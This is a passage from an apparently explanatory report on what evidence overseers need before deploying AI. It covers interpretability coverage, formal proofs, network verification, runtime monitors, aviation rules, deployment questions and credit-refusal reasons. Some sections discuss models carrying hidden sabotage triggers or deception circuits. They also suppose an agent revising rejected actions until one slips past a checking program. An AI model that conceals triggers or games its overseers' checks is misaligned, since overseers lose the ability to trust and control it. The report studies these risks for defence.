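To bring this probability below 0.1 per cent, the team would have to examine more than 99 per cent of the computation. If the team recognised only 60 per cent of the circuits it came across, searching 30 per cent of the computation would leave the probability at about 8.4 per cent.

This calculation is optimistic because it relies on Barez and colleagues' stated assumption that the team can measure coverage. It also assumes that deception occurs in one place, but a model may have several pathways to the same behaviour, so a backup may still operate after the team removes a circuit it has found. Feature labels can also be unreliable. In a second example from Barez and colleagues, a team checks the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds no problem, but a feature with a harmless label could still contribute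 to deception.

Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state exactly what they searched, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the 10 per cent of connections with the highest attribution scores. That wording is accurate, but such a search could still miss the bank's hidden trigger, because the trigger's connections would have attribution scores close to zero on ordinary applications.

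## When can checking outputs replace understanding the model?

The bank has to worry about how its network works partly because it can't check whether a decision was right until long afterwards, if ever. Some other answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes trial and error, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. After that check, it doesn't matter whether the answer came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

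### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof is the clearest case where checking outputs can replace understanding the model. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages and took months to verify. Lean can check every line of Claude's proof, even though nobody is going to read them all or explain how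 Claude arrived at each one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing computer-checked proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that a particular formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains what the user still has to trust, including Lean's logic and the kernel itself. Authors can also add axioms, so users should have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on and check that only the three standard ones appear. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends the tool comparator. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation and checks that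 it proves the theorem in that file.

Even comparator cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum. One is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty, and a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third is trivially true because it states only that for every point *y* there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large, and *x* can be *y* itself. The trivial version is the more dangerous mistake because Lean will accept a proof of it and someone may then cite it as the real theorem, whereas the false version has no sound proof. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), in its instructions to the model, calls this kind of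 error the most common failure in translating mathematics into formal language.

A checked proof also doesn't show that the written argument that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, which relied on the incorrect factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

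Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written argument is wrong. Lean's check is enough for someone who only needs the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger estimate has to check it separately.

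### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about software

The same division of labour works for software. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in open-source libraries by fuzzing them, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. A fuzz test contains a simple specification that the program should finish normally on any input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned these tests into formal statements. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

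The proofs cover 239 entry points (the places where a fuzz test calls a library) in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the program exits without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it shouldn't). There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, far too many to test, and the statistical bounds discussed earlier would apply only to inputs resembling those tested. The proofs apply to every input under the limit, including any that an attacker designs.

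The guarantee applies only to a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what Leip's company believes is the first published proof of this kind for a program on x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model.

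The property is also weak, since a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it unless the fuzz test checked the file's contents. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

Besides writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Where Claude patched a library first, the proof covers the patched version. OpenNET reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long, while Keles says Claude wrote a billion lines for the project. Either would be far too much for people to review.

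An experiment on another verified program, a version of the compression software zlib written in Lean, suggests how well such proofs protect against bugs in practice. One of the program's main theorems states that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack the program without telling it that the code had been verified. In about 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the part of the program that reads archive files, which no proof covered.

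These proofs are about the programs, not about Claude. They would be just as valid if Claude had a hidden goal, because any attempt to slip in a memory error would have made the proof fail. But they don't cover the next program Claude writes, which needs its own proof.

### Proving something about a network

A neural network is also a mathematical function, so it is possible to prove properties of the network itself. The usual property is local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input cannot alter its classification. For an input *x* and a tolerance *ε*, a verifier tries to prove that

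if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*, then *f* puts *x*′ in the same class as *x*.

For a photograph, *x*ᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. The verifier can't test every *x*′, so it calculates limits on what each unit can output, using the limits for one layer to calculate those for the next.

Suppose a tiny network calculates a refusal score max(0, *x* + 1) − max(0, *x*), and a bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.25. A verifier has to show that everyone with *x* between −0.5 and 0.5 is refused. The first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the score must lie between 0 and 1.5. This range is too wide to prove refusal, because it combines the lowest first term with the highest second term, which never occur together. The verifier can narrow it by splitting the inputs at zero. When *x* is zero or less, the second term is 0 and the first is at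 least 0.5. When *x* is positive, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.5 in both cases, so everyone in the range is refused. But each unit that might need splitting can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce 2⁵⁰ cases.

An annual competition shows which problems researchers consider within reach. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

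| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Researchers and companies proposed these problems, and a tool could run out of time on one. The difficulty depends on how much of the input can change as well as on the network's size, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. The transformer problems therefore used networks with only two or three layers, which classified about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly.

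When a verifier reports that a property fails, it must supply an input that violates the property, and anyone can run the network on that input to check. A report that the property holds has no such simple test. The competition therefore gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

A robustness proof also doesn't show that the network's answers are correct. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign in one photograph, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical photographs. Proving that it recognises stop signs would require a mathematical definition of what counts as a picture of a stop sign, which nobody has.

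One problem in the competition, involving a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, partly avoids this difficulty. A second network, attached to the first, generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. The verifier then has to handle only four inputs, but the proof covers only the images that the second network can generate.

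Engineers can write better specifications when the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied rules for a network that estimates the remaining life of a component. One kind of rule requires the estimate to stay within a set range whenever the sensor readings fall within given limits. A verifier needs white-box access to the network's weights to prove such a rule, but nobody has to understand what the weights represent.

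### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also prove that a whole machine stays safe without verifying the complex controller that operates it. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the machine and hands control to a simple backup controller if the machine is about to reach a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must not cross a boundary. The drone is travelling towards the boundary at speed *v*, the switch takes *τ* seconds and the backup can slow the drone at a rate *a*. The monitor has to switch while the distance to the boundary is at least

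*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 4 + 40 = 44 metres to stop. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the position sensor, but the network can behave in any way. They also have to get the physics right. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 54 metres and overshoots the boundary by 10 metres.

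Some American F-16 fighters have a system like this for human pilots. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It does this no matter why the pilot failed to act, so it doesn't need a theory of how the pilot's brain works.

However, the monitor must be able to measure whether the machine is safe. A drone can measure its distance from a boundary with a satellite receiver. To avoid hitting pedestrians, a driverless car has to detect them, and if another neural network does the detecting, engineers still have to show that this network is reliable. The backup also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe for a small drone over an empty field, but it can cause a crash on a freeway.

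### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators look at how software was developed as well as how it performs in tests, because no practical test could demonstrate the failure rates they want. The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets requirements according to how much harm a failure could cause. Software whose failure could bring down the aircraft must meet 71 objectives, many of which concern how developers designed and built it. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to requirements so that nothing in the program lacks a purpose. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

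Developers must also show that their tests exercised the code thoroughly. If a rule applies when the landing gear is down and the speed is low, they need one test with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true, to show that each condition affects the result.

Neither requirement means much for a neural network. Its code is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, so a single input runs nearly all of it, and no particular weight implements a function such as "recognise a runway". In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers would define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that the data represent those conditions. They would keep the test data separate from the training data, justify the claim that performance will carry over to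 new inputs, and test whether the component remains stable when inputs change slightly. They would also have to show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained, and monitor whether it stays within its intended conditions.

EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The agency asks for explanations suited to the people who use or investigate the system, but not for an account of how the weights produce its outputs. In November 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications. As a compromise, EASA accepts evidence about data and training in place of the line-by-line link between requirement and code. This evidence is weaker because good data don't determine which patterns a network will learn.

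### Where checking fails

Often there is no specification to check against. Suppose an online shop's software lets a customer claim the same refund twice. The software doesn't crash, so a checker can catch the bug only if someone has specified that each refund is payable once. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such bugs as violations of implicit rules that automated tools rarely detect. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the model and the specification becomes the hard part. Keles doubts that some software, such as user interfaces, has a complete specification. Much of what people ask of language models, such as advice or a fair summary, is similarly hard to specify.

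Checking outputs works best when people can delay an action until the check is complete, or undo it afterwards. A mathematician can wait for Lean to check a proof before using the theorem, but a self-driving car has only a fraction of a second in which to brake. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant is harmed at once, and no later event will show whether she would have repaid.

The checker may also be too weak for the task, and letting the model try again makes this worse. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrong answers. A single wrong answer then has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. If the model submits ten different wrong answers, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Kleppmann's cycle of rejection and retry is safe with a proof checker because an invalid proof has almost no chance of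 passing. With human reviewers, or a short list of software tests, an overseer also needs to know how many attempts the model made before one passed.

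## Which features of a deployment decide what evidence is needed?

The evidence an overseer should ask for depends on the deployment as well as the model. A company could use one language model both to suggest subject lines for its newsletters and to choose which job applicants to interview. The company would understand the model's internals equally poorly in both uses, but an overseer could still approve the subject lines after an afternoon of testing and refuse to let the model choose applicants.

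### Published criteria

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed an early criterion in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that developers cannot write down everything they want from the system. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is, but they can calculate how unsure they are and allow for it, which they can't do for a requirement they have left out. For example, a clinical system might aim to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.

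Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if it has been studied and validated in real use well enough that people trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A mistake in collision avoidance can kill hundreds of people, so on this view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanations.

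The criterion helps show where a test may have missed something, but an explanation may miss it too. In the X-ray and dog-breed experiments, explanations mostly failed to reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. Once someone notices that the clinical system ignores adherence, a trial can measure adherence like any other outcome. Nearly every ambitious use of AI has an incomplete goal, so the criterion alone would rule out very little.

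Barez and colleagues ask the narrower question of when an overseer needs a mechanistic account. They list four purposes: identifying intentions that a model's outputs conceal, understanding how it produces a behaviour, verifying that it lacks a capability, and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. The second requires a mechanistic account almost by definition. For the other three, an overseer may have alternatives, such as a robustness proof or a backup controller. Barez and colleagues report that safety researchers have not agreed on whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee safety in some other way, but they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

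An overseer may need an account of a model's internals that nobody can supply. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sets eight requirements for such an audit. Experts in the field of use, such as doctors, must define the safety properties. Technical auditors must then locate the relevant circuits, validate them, and explain their findings in the experts' terms, with an estimate of coverage. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors must verify that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

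According to the paper, current methods fail on two of the eight: locating circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully into the experts' concepts while measuring how much of the model the translation covers. A hospital could therefore define exactly what it wants to rule out and still receive a report that its doctors can't interpret and that covers an unknown fraction of the model.

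Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the findings do not support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They apply the term mainly to behavioural tests, but it applies equally to a report of "no deception circuit" with low coverage.

### Seven questions

An overseer can combine these criteria with what testing, explanations, internal methods and output checks can each establish, and ask seven questions about a proposed use:

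1. Can testers measure the failure rate that people are willing to tolerate?
2. Will the inputs stay like the ones in the tests?
3. Could the system, or an adversary, exploit a difference between test and use?
4. Can someone check the outputs before anyone acts on them?
5. Will people notice any harm, and can they reverse it?
6. Does anyone have a right to a reason?
7. If a claim still lacks support, does a validated method exist for establishing it from the model's internals?

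A behavioural guarantee is enough to show how often the system fails if testers can measure the failure rate, the inputs in use will stay similar to those tested, and nothing is likely to exploit a difference between testing and use. If any of these conditions isn't met, the overseer should look for a way to check outputs. If there is a good check, most of the evidence has to be about the checker instead of the model. If there isn't, the operator can release the system to a few users and withdraw it if it goes wrong, as long as people will notice the harm and can undo it. When none of this works, the safety claim has to depend on evidence about the model's internals or about how the developer made it. Any right people have to a reason for the system's decisions has to be addressed separately, whatever the error rate.

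A validated method is one that has found the property in models known to have it, with a measured rate of misses. Suppose researchers plant hidden triggers in 29 models and a method finds every one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they can then be 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 90 per cent of such triggers (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If an auditor begins with a 10 per cent suspicion, and the method catches 90 per cent of triggers and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the suspicion to

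(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent

By comparison, the search of 30 per cent of a model's computation reduced the same suspicion only to 7.2 per cent. But the improvement applies only to triggers like the planted ones, and a real saboteur would try to use a different kind.

Here are plausible answers for three systems:

| Question | Spam filter | Hiring screen | Power-grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
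| Can testers measure the failure rate? | Yes, with a few thousand messages | Partly: nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed | Only in a simulator |
| Will inputs stay similar? | No, but new examples arrive every day | Not if the jobs or the applicants change | No, the grid and the weather change |
| Could anyone exploit a difference? | Yes, spammers | Yes, applicants who learn what it rewards | Yes, attackers |
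| Can someone check outputs? | Yes, the recipient | Not reliably | Mostly, by calculating the effect on the grid |
| Is harm visible and reversible? | Usually both | Usually neither | Visible but not reversible |
| Does anyone have a right to a reason? | Rarely | Yes | Not for each action |
| Does a validated internal method exist? | The provider doesn't need one | Not for a large network | Not for hidden triggers |

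### An agent that switches power lines

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI agent to open and close the switches that route electricity. The agent would take 10,000 actions a day, and the operator would tolerate one serious failure, such as a city-wide blackout, in ten years. Over ten years the agent takes

10,000 × 365.25 × 10 ≈ 36.5 million actions

so the tolerable failure rate is about 1 in 36.5 million. By the rule of three, testers need 3 × 36.5 million, or about 110 million, representative trials without a failure. The agent would take 30 years to perform that many actions in service.

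This target is also fairly lenient. A system that fails once in ten years on average has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in any decade. An operator who wanted a 90 per cent chance of a decade without failures would need about a billion clean trials.

A simulator makes this many trials practical. At a tenth of a second per trial, 110 million trials would take one computer about four months, or 100 computers a little over a day. Making the trials representative is harder, since nearly all of them would be routine.

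Suppose that only one action in a million, or about one every 100 days, happens in a dangerous situation, such as a storm that has already brought down two lines. If the agent can cause a blackout only in those situations, testers can skip the routine trials and run 110 independent trials in dangerous situations. If the agent passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate in dangerous situations would be 3/110, or 2.7 per cent. Multiplying by one in a million gives 2.7 in 100 million for all actions, the same bound as before.

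This shortcut replaces about 110 million trials with 110, but only if the testers know which situations are dangerous and how often they occur. Studying the agent's weights would not tell them this, because these are facts about the power grid. If dangerous situations are ten times as common as the testers thought, the operator could have a blackout every year. New solar farms may create situations that the simulator doesn't include, and an attacker who can falsify sensor readings will look for such situations.

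The operator should therefore not rely only on testing the agent. Before a switch moves, a separate program can calculate where the power would flow and block actions that would overload a line. If this program misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the agent can propose a dangerous action as often as once in 36,500 and still meet the target. Showing that the agent stays within this limit takes about 110,000 trials in which it proposes no dangerous action. Testers also need to see the checking program catch all of 3,000 dangerous actions. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

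The calculation assumes that the program catches the agent's dangerous actions at least as reliably as it caught the dangerous actions in its own test. That would be false if the agent and the program used the same outdated map of the grid, or if the agent revised each rejected action until a version got through. Blocking actions also doesn't help when the agent fails to take an action it should have taken, so the operator needs an alarm and a backup controller for those cases.

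With these precautions, the operator can manage ordinary mistakes without understanding the agent's internals. Sabotage is harder to rule out, because a hidden trigger could make the agent take a series of switching actions that are each safe but together leave the grid unable to survive the next storm. If the operator can't write a check for such sequences, it needs to show that the agent has no such trigger, which no current method can do for a large neural network.

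### A spam filter and a hiring screen

A spam filter also faces adversaries, who are more active than the grid's. Spammers rewrite their messages as soon as a filter starts to catch them, so last month's test results don't reliably predict this month's performance. The provider still doesn't need to understand the filter's internals, because users report the spam that gets through and the provider can retrain the filter on it. If users will tolerate the loss of one genuine message in 1,000, it is enough to test the filter on 3,000 recent genuine messages and find no errors.

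Much of this depends on the spam folder, where recipients can find wrongly blocked messages. If the provider deleted suspected spam instead, they might never learn about a job offer, and the harm would be neither visible nor reversible. The provider would then need a much lower error rate, even with the same model.

The hiring screen has the same measurement problem as the loan model, but testers can still measure some of what matters. With 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and about 10 per cent invited to interview, the standard error of the difference between the groups' invitation rates is about 0.6 percentage points, so a gap of two points would be hard to attribute to chance. Testers can also change the name on an application and run it again to see whether the result changes. Seth and Sankarapu are probably right that such claims about bias need only behavioural evidence, provided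 testers know which groups to compare.

The rejected applicant's right to a reason is a separate consideration. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. They consider such violations a strong argument against opaque systems. The law has moved in this direction too. Young (2022) reported that some US states required companies that use algorithms in hiring to explain the steps of the process. An article of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately.

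It is less clear what a good reason would contain. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, think that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend more on understanding why the decision is correct than on seeing how the algorithm works. This seems partly right. A complete description of the model's internals might show that the screen rejected someone for a seven-month gap in employment, but it would not show whether such a gap makes anyone worse at the job.

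However, if the employer could justify a decision without giving a faithful account of how it was made, it could look for a respectable reason afterwards. The applicant needs to know what counted against her and why it should count. With a short scorecard, the employer can see what counted, but it still has to show that those items are relevant to the job.

### When nobody can supply the evidence

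An overseer who needs understanding and can't get it may be able to restrict the use, choose a simpler model or refuse deployment.

A restriction has to limit what a failure can do. Requiring a person to approve each of the grid agent's actions would not achieve this, because nobody can properly review 10,000 actions a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. A better restriction would let the agent make only changes that the operator can reverse before they cause damage, and leave the rest to engineers. For decisions about people, Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, opposes uses that largely replace the human decision and leave people to check outputs. Buijsman accepts opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, so long as someone can explain the decision. For instance, an employer might use a network to find applicants its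 recruiters had overlooked, then have a recruiter assess each one and give reasons.

A simpler model is often the best solution for a hiring screen, for the reasons Rudin gives. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also treats interpretability as crucial for high-stakes decisions and important for finding faults. The grid operator could use a list of switching plans that engineers have worked out in advance. The list might waste some power or restore supply more slowly than the agent, but the operator can measure the difference by running both in the same simulator.

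Whether to refuse deployment depends on the alternative. If human operators cause a blackout every five years, and testers can show that an agent would cause one every eight, the agent would be an improvement even though it misses the ten-year target. Barez and colleagues warn that waiting for complete understanding delays both the benefits of a system and what people would learn from using it. They would generally let developers deploy a system once it meets rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions such as high-stakes domains. The case for refusal is strongest when the harm is irreversible, the existing method works tolerably well and the unsupported claim is about sabotage or concealment. In that situation, further ordinary tests would do little to reduce the doubt.

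### Do machines face a double standard?

The employer might object that its human recruiters don't face any of these demands. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make a version of this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). People give reasons for their decisions, but the reasons are often rationalisations, and nobody can inspect the process behind them. A loan officer may be reacting to an applicant's clothes. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, even though the judge may not know where that view came from.

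Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but object to the idea that it should describe a machine's inner workings. When someone asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, a good answer is that she is saving for a house, and a description of her neurons would be useless. Likewise, they think a driver who wants cheaper insurance mainly needs to know how much each factor counted, or that driving less at night would have lowered the price. They worry that a stricter rule would keep accurate systems out of courts and hospitals while equally opaque people went on making worse decisions.

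They also consider whether a model deserves more scrutiny because it may decide about millions of people. They answer that some officials also make decisions on that scale, and that the standard should rise with the stakes for people and machines alike. In practice they concede a good deal, since one model that screens applicants for 500 employers would face a higher standard than a recruiter at any one of them.

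Philosophers who defend a higher standard for machines point to the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would be true but would not help them. The defenders add that engineers can inspect and change a machine's design, which nobody can do with a brain, and so bear more responsibility for it. Some networks also rely on combinations of pixels that correspond to no everyday idea, so nobody can translate their "reasons" into human ones.

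The crash is good evidence that repairing a system requires knowing its design. It is weaker evidence that approving a system does, because testers could have fed the software a false reading from one sensor and watched what it did. The software was also ordinary code that investigators could read, rather than a trained network.

Hill gives a more persuasive reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He accepts that people may be as opaque as machines, but argues that their opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so they resemble one another and fail in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Human-sounding reasons from an AI system don't remove that danger and could disguise it.

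This justifies asking for more evidence about a machine than about a person, though Hill allows that the difference might disappear for a kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. The extra evidence need not come from the machine's internals. Machines can be tested in ways that people can't. An employer can't make a recruiter forget an applicant and judge her again under another name, but it can run the same application through a hiring screen under different names, thousands of times, before the screen rejects anyone.

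## What must a lender know about its model to refuse a loan?

People refused credit in the United States have had a right to an explanation since the 1970s, while similar rights in hiring are fairly new. Lawmakers designed the credit rule for loan officers and simple scorecards, but lenders now have to follow it when they use neural networks they can't interpret. Credit is therefore a good test of how much a lender must understand about its model to give a reason for a refusal.

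### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to notify her of the refusal within 30 days after receiving her completed application. This adverse action notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must state the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that she missed a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

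Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be factors it actually scored or considered, and it may not leave out a principal one. Listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The notice therefore lists factors without explaining how the model combined them.

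The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has published two circulars on how this duty applies to complicated models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms that prevent a lender from identifying its specific reasons. The CFPB's position was that a lender must meet the duty even if its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, but the withdrawal did not create an exception for opaque models, because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circular only interpreted.

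The sample forms that accompany Regulation B list common reasons for refusing credit, such as insufficient income. The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), advised that a lender using AI may not rely on this checklist if the listed reasons are inaccurate or not specific enough. The CFPB has since archived its web page for the circular. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US consumer-rights organisation, marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn in its online library, but not the 2023 one. Whatever the 2023 circular's status, a lender that ticks a false reason breaches Regulation B.

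### Reasons from a scorecard

The commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender to identify its reasons for refusing an applicant who scored below the pass mark on its scorecard. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average.

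| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 45 | 50 | 5 | 62 | 17 |
| Share of card limit used | 15 | 35 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 45 | 25 | 38 | 18 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 25 | 0 | 33 | 8 |
| Total | 105 | 155 | 50 | 183 | 78 |

The age of her oldest account ranks first in one comparison and her card use in the other. The lender may use either method, or another that gives substantially similar results, so even a scorecard doesn't produce a single correct ranking of the factors. But anyone with the scorecard and the averages can reproduce each ranking by subtraction.

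Addressing the top reason may also not be her best route to approval. Suppose the scorecard gives 60 points for using less than 30 per cent of a card limit and 50 for an account more than ten years old. Paying down her cards would gain her 45 points, exactly enough for approval. An older account would gain her only 30, so the lender would still refuse her.

### Why a network's reasons are ambiguous

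Both comparisons require each factor to have its own points. A network has no such points, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

Suppose a network scores applicants on the same scale and gives 200 to someone with a clean record. A late payment lowers the score by 40. High card use and a new credit file together lower it by 60, but neither has any effect alone. An applicant with all three problems scores 100, and the lender refuses her.

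The lender could rank the three factors by how many points the applicant would regain if each one changed alone. It could also use Shapley values, which would split the joint penalty equally between card use and the new file.

| Factor | Points regained if it alone changes | Shapley value | Result if it alone changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card use | 60 | 30 | 160, approved |
| New credit file | 60 | 30 | 160, approved |
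| Late payment | 40 | 40 | 140, refused |

The late payment is the least important factor in the first ranking and the most important in the second. A lender that gave it as the only reason could justify that choice with a respectable method, but the applicant could clear the late payment from her record and be refused again. The lender can list every factor when there are only three, but with hundreds of inputs it has to choose, and the ranking method affects which reasons the applicant is given.

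The lender also has to decide what counts as one factor. Suppose a network takes twelve months of rent payments as separate inputs, and each month lowers an applicant's score by 4 points. If four other factors lower her score by 10 points each, rent won't appear in a list of the top four, even though her rent payments lower it by 48 points in total, more than any other factor.

Retraining can also change the reasons. Caraker and colleagues found that the order of two related inputs may depend on the random seed. Two people with identical records, one refused before an update and the other after it, could therefore receive different notices that are equally accurate.

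Lenders accept these difficulties because better predictions could let them lend to more people. FinRegLab (2026), a US research organisation that studies credit technology, calculates that a 4 per cent increase in approvals at the thresholds mainstream lenders are likely to use would have added about 2 million credit card accounts and 150,000 mortgages at 2023 levels. It also reports that uncertainty about what regulators expect has slowed adoption of machine learning, particularly at small and mid-sized banks.

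In 2022, the same organisation and researchers at Stanford University published tests of open-source explanation tools and tools from seven companies on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's refusals, but no tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how the lender chose and used the tool. A lender with a neural network can therefore probably give accurate reasons for a refusal, but it has to test the tool on its own model first and can't rely on the vendor's general record.

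A lender can instead use a model that needs no separate tool to explain it. The points model by Chen and colleagues grew out of an entry to a 2018 competition in which FICO invited teams to explain black-box predictions of credit risk. The team, which included Rudin, submitted a model that people could read, and it won a special award from FICO. It predicted about as well as the black boxes the team compared it with. The comparison used one dataset whose features people had already prepared, so it doesn't show that a points model would match a network trained on raw bank transactions.

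### Accurate reasons and unfair lending

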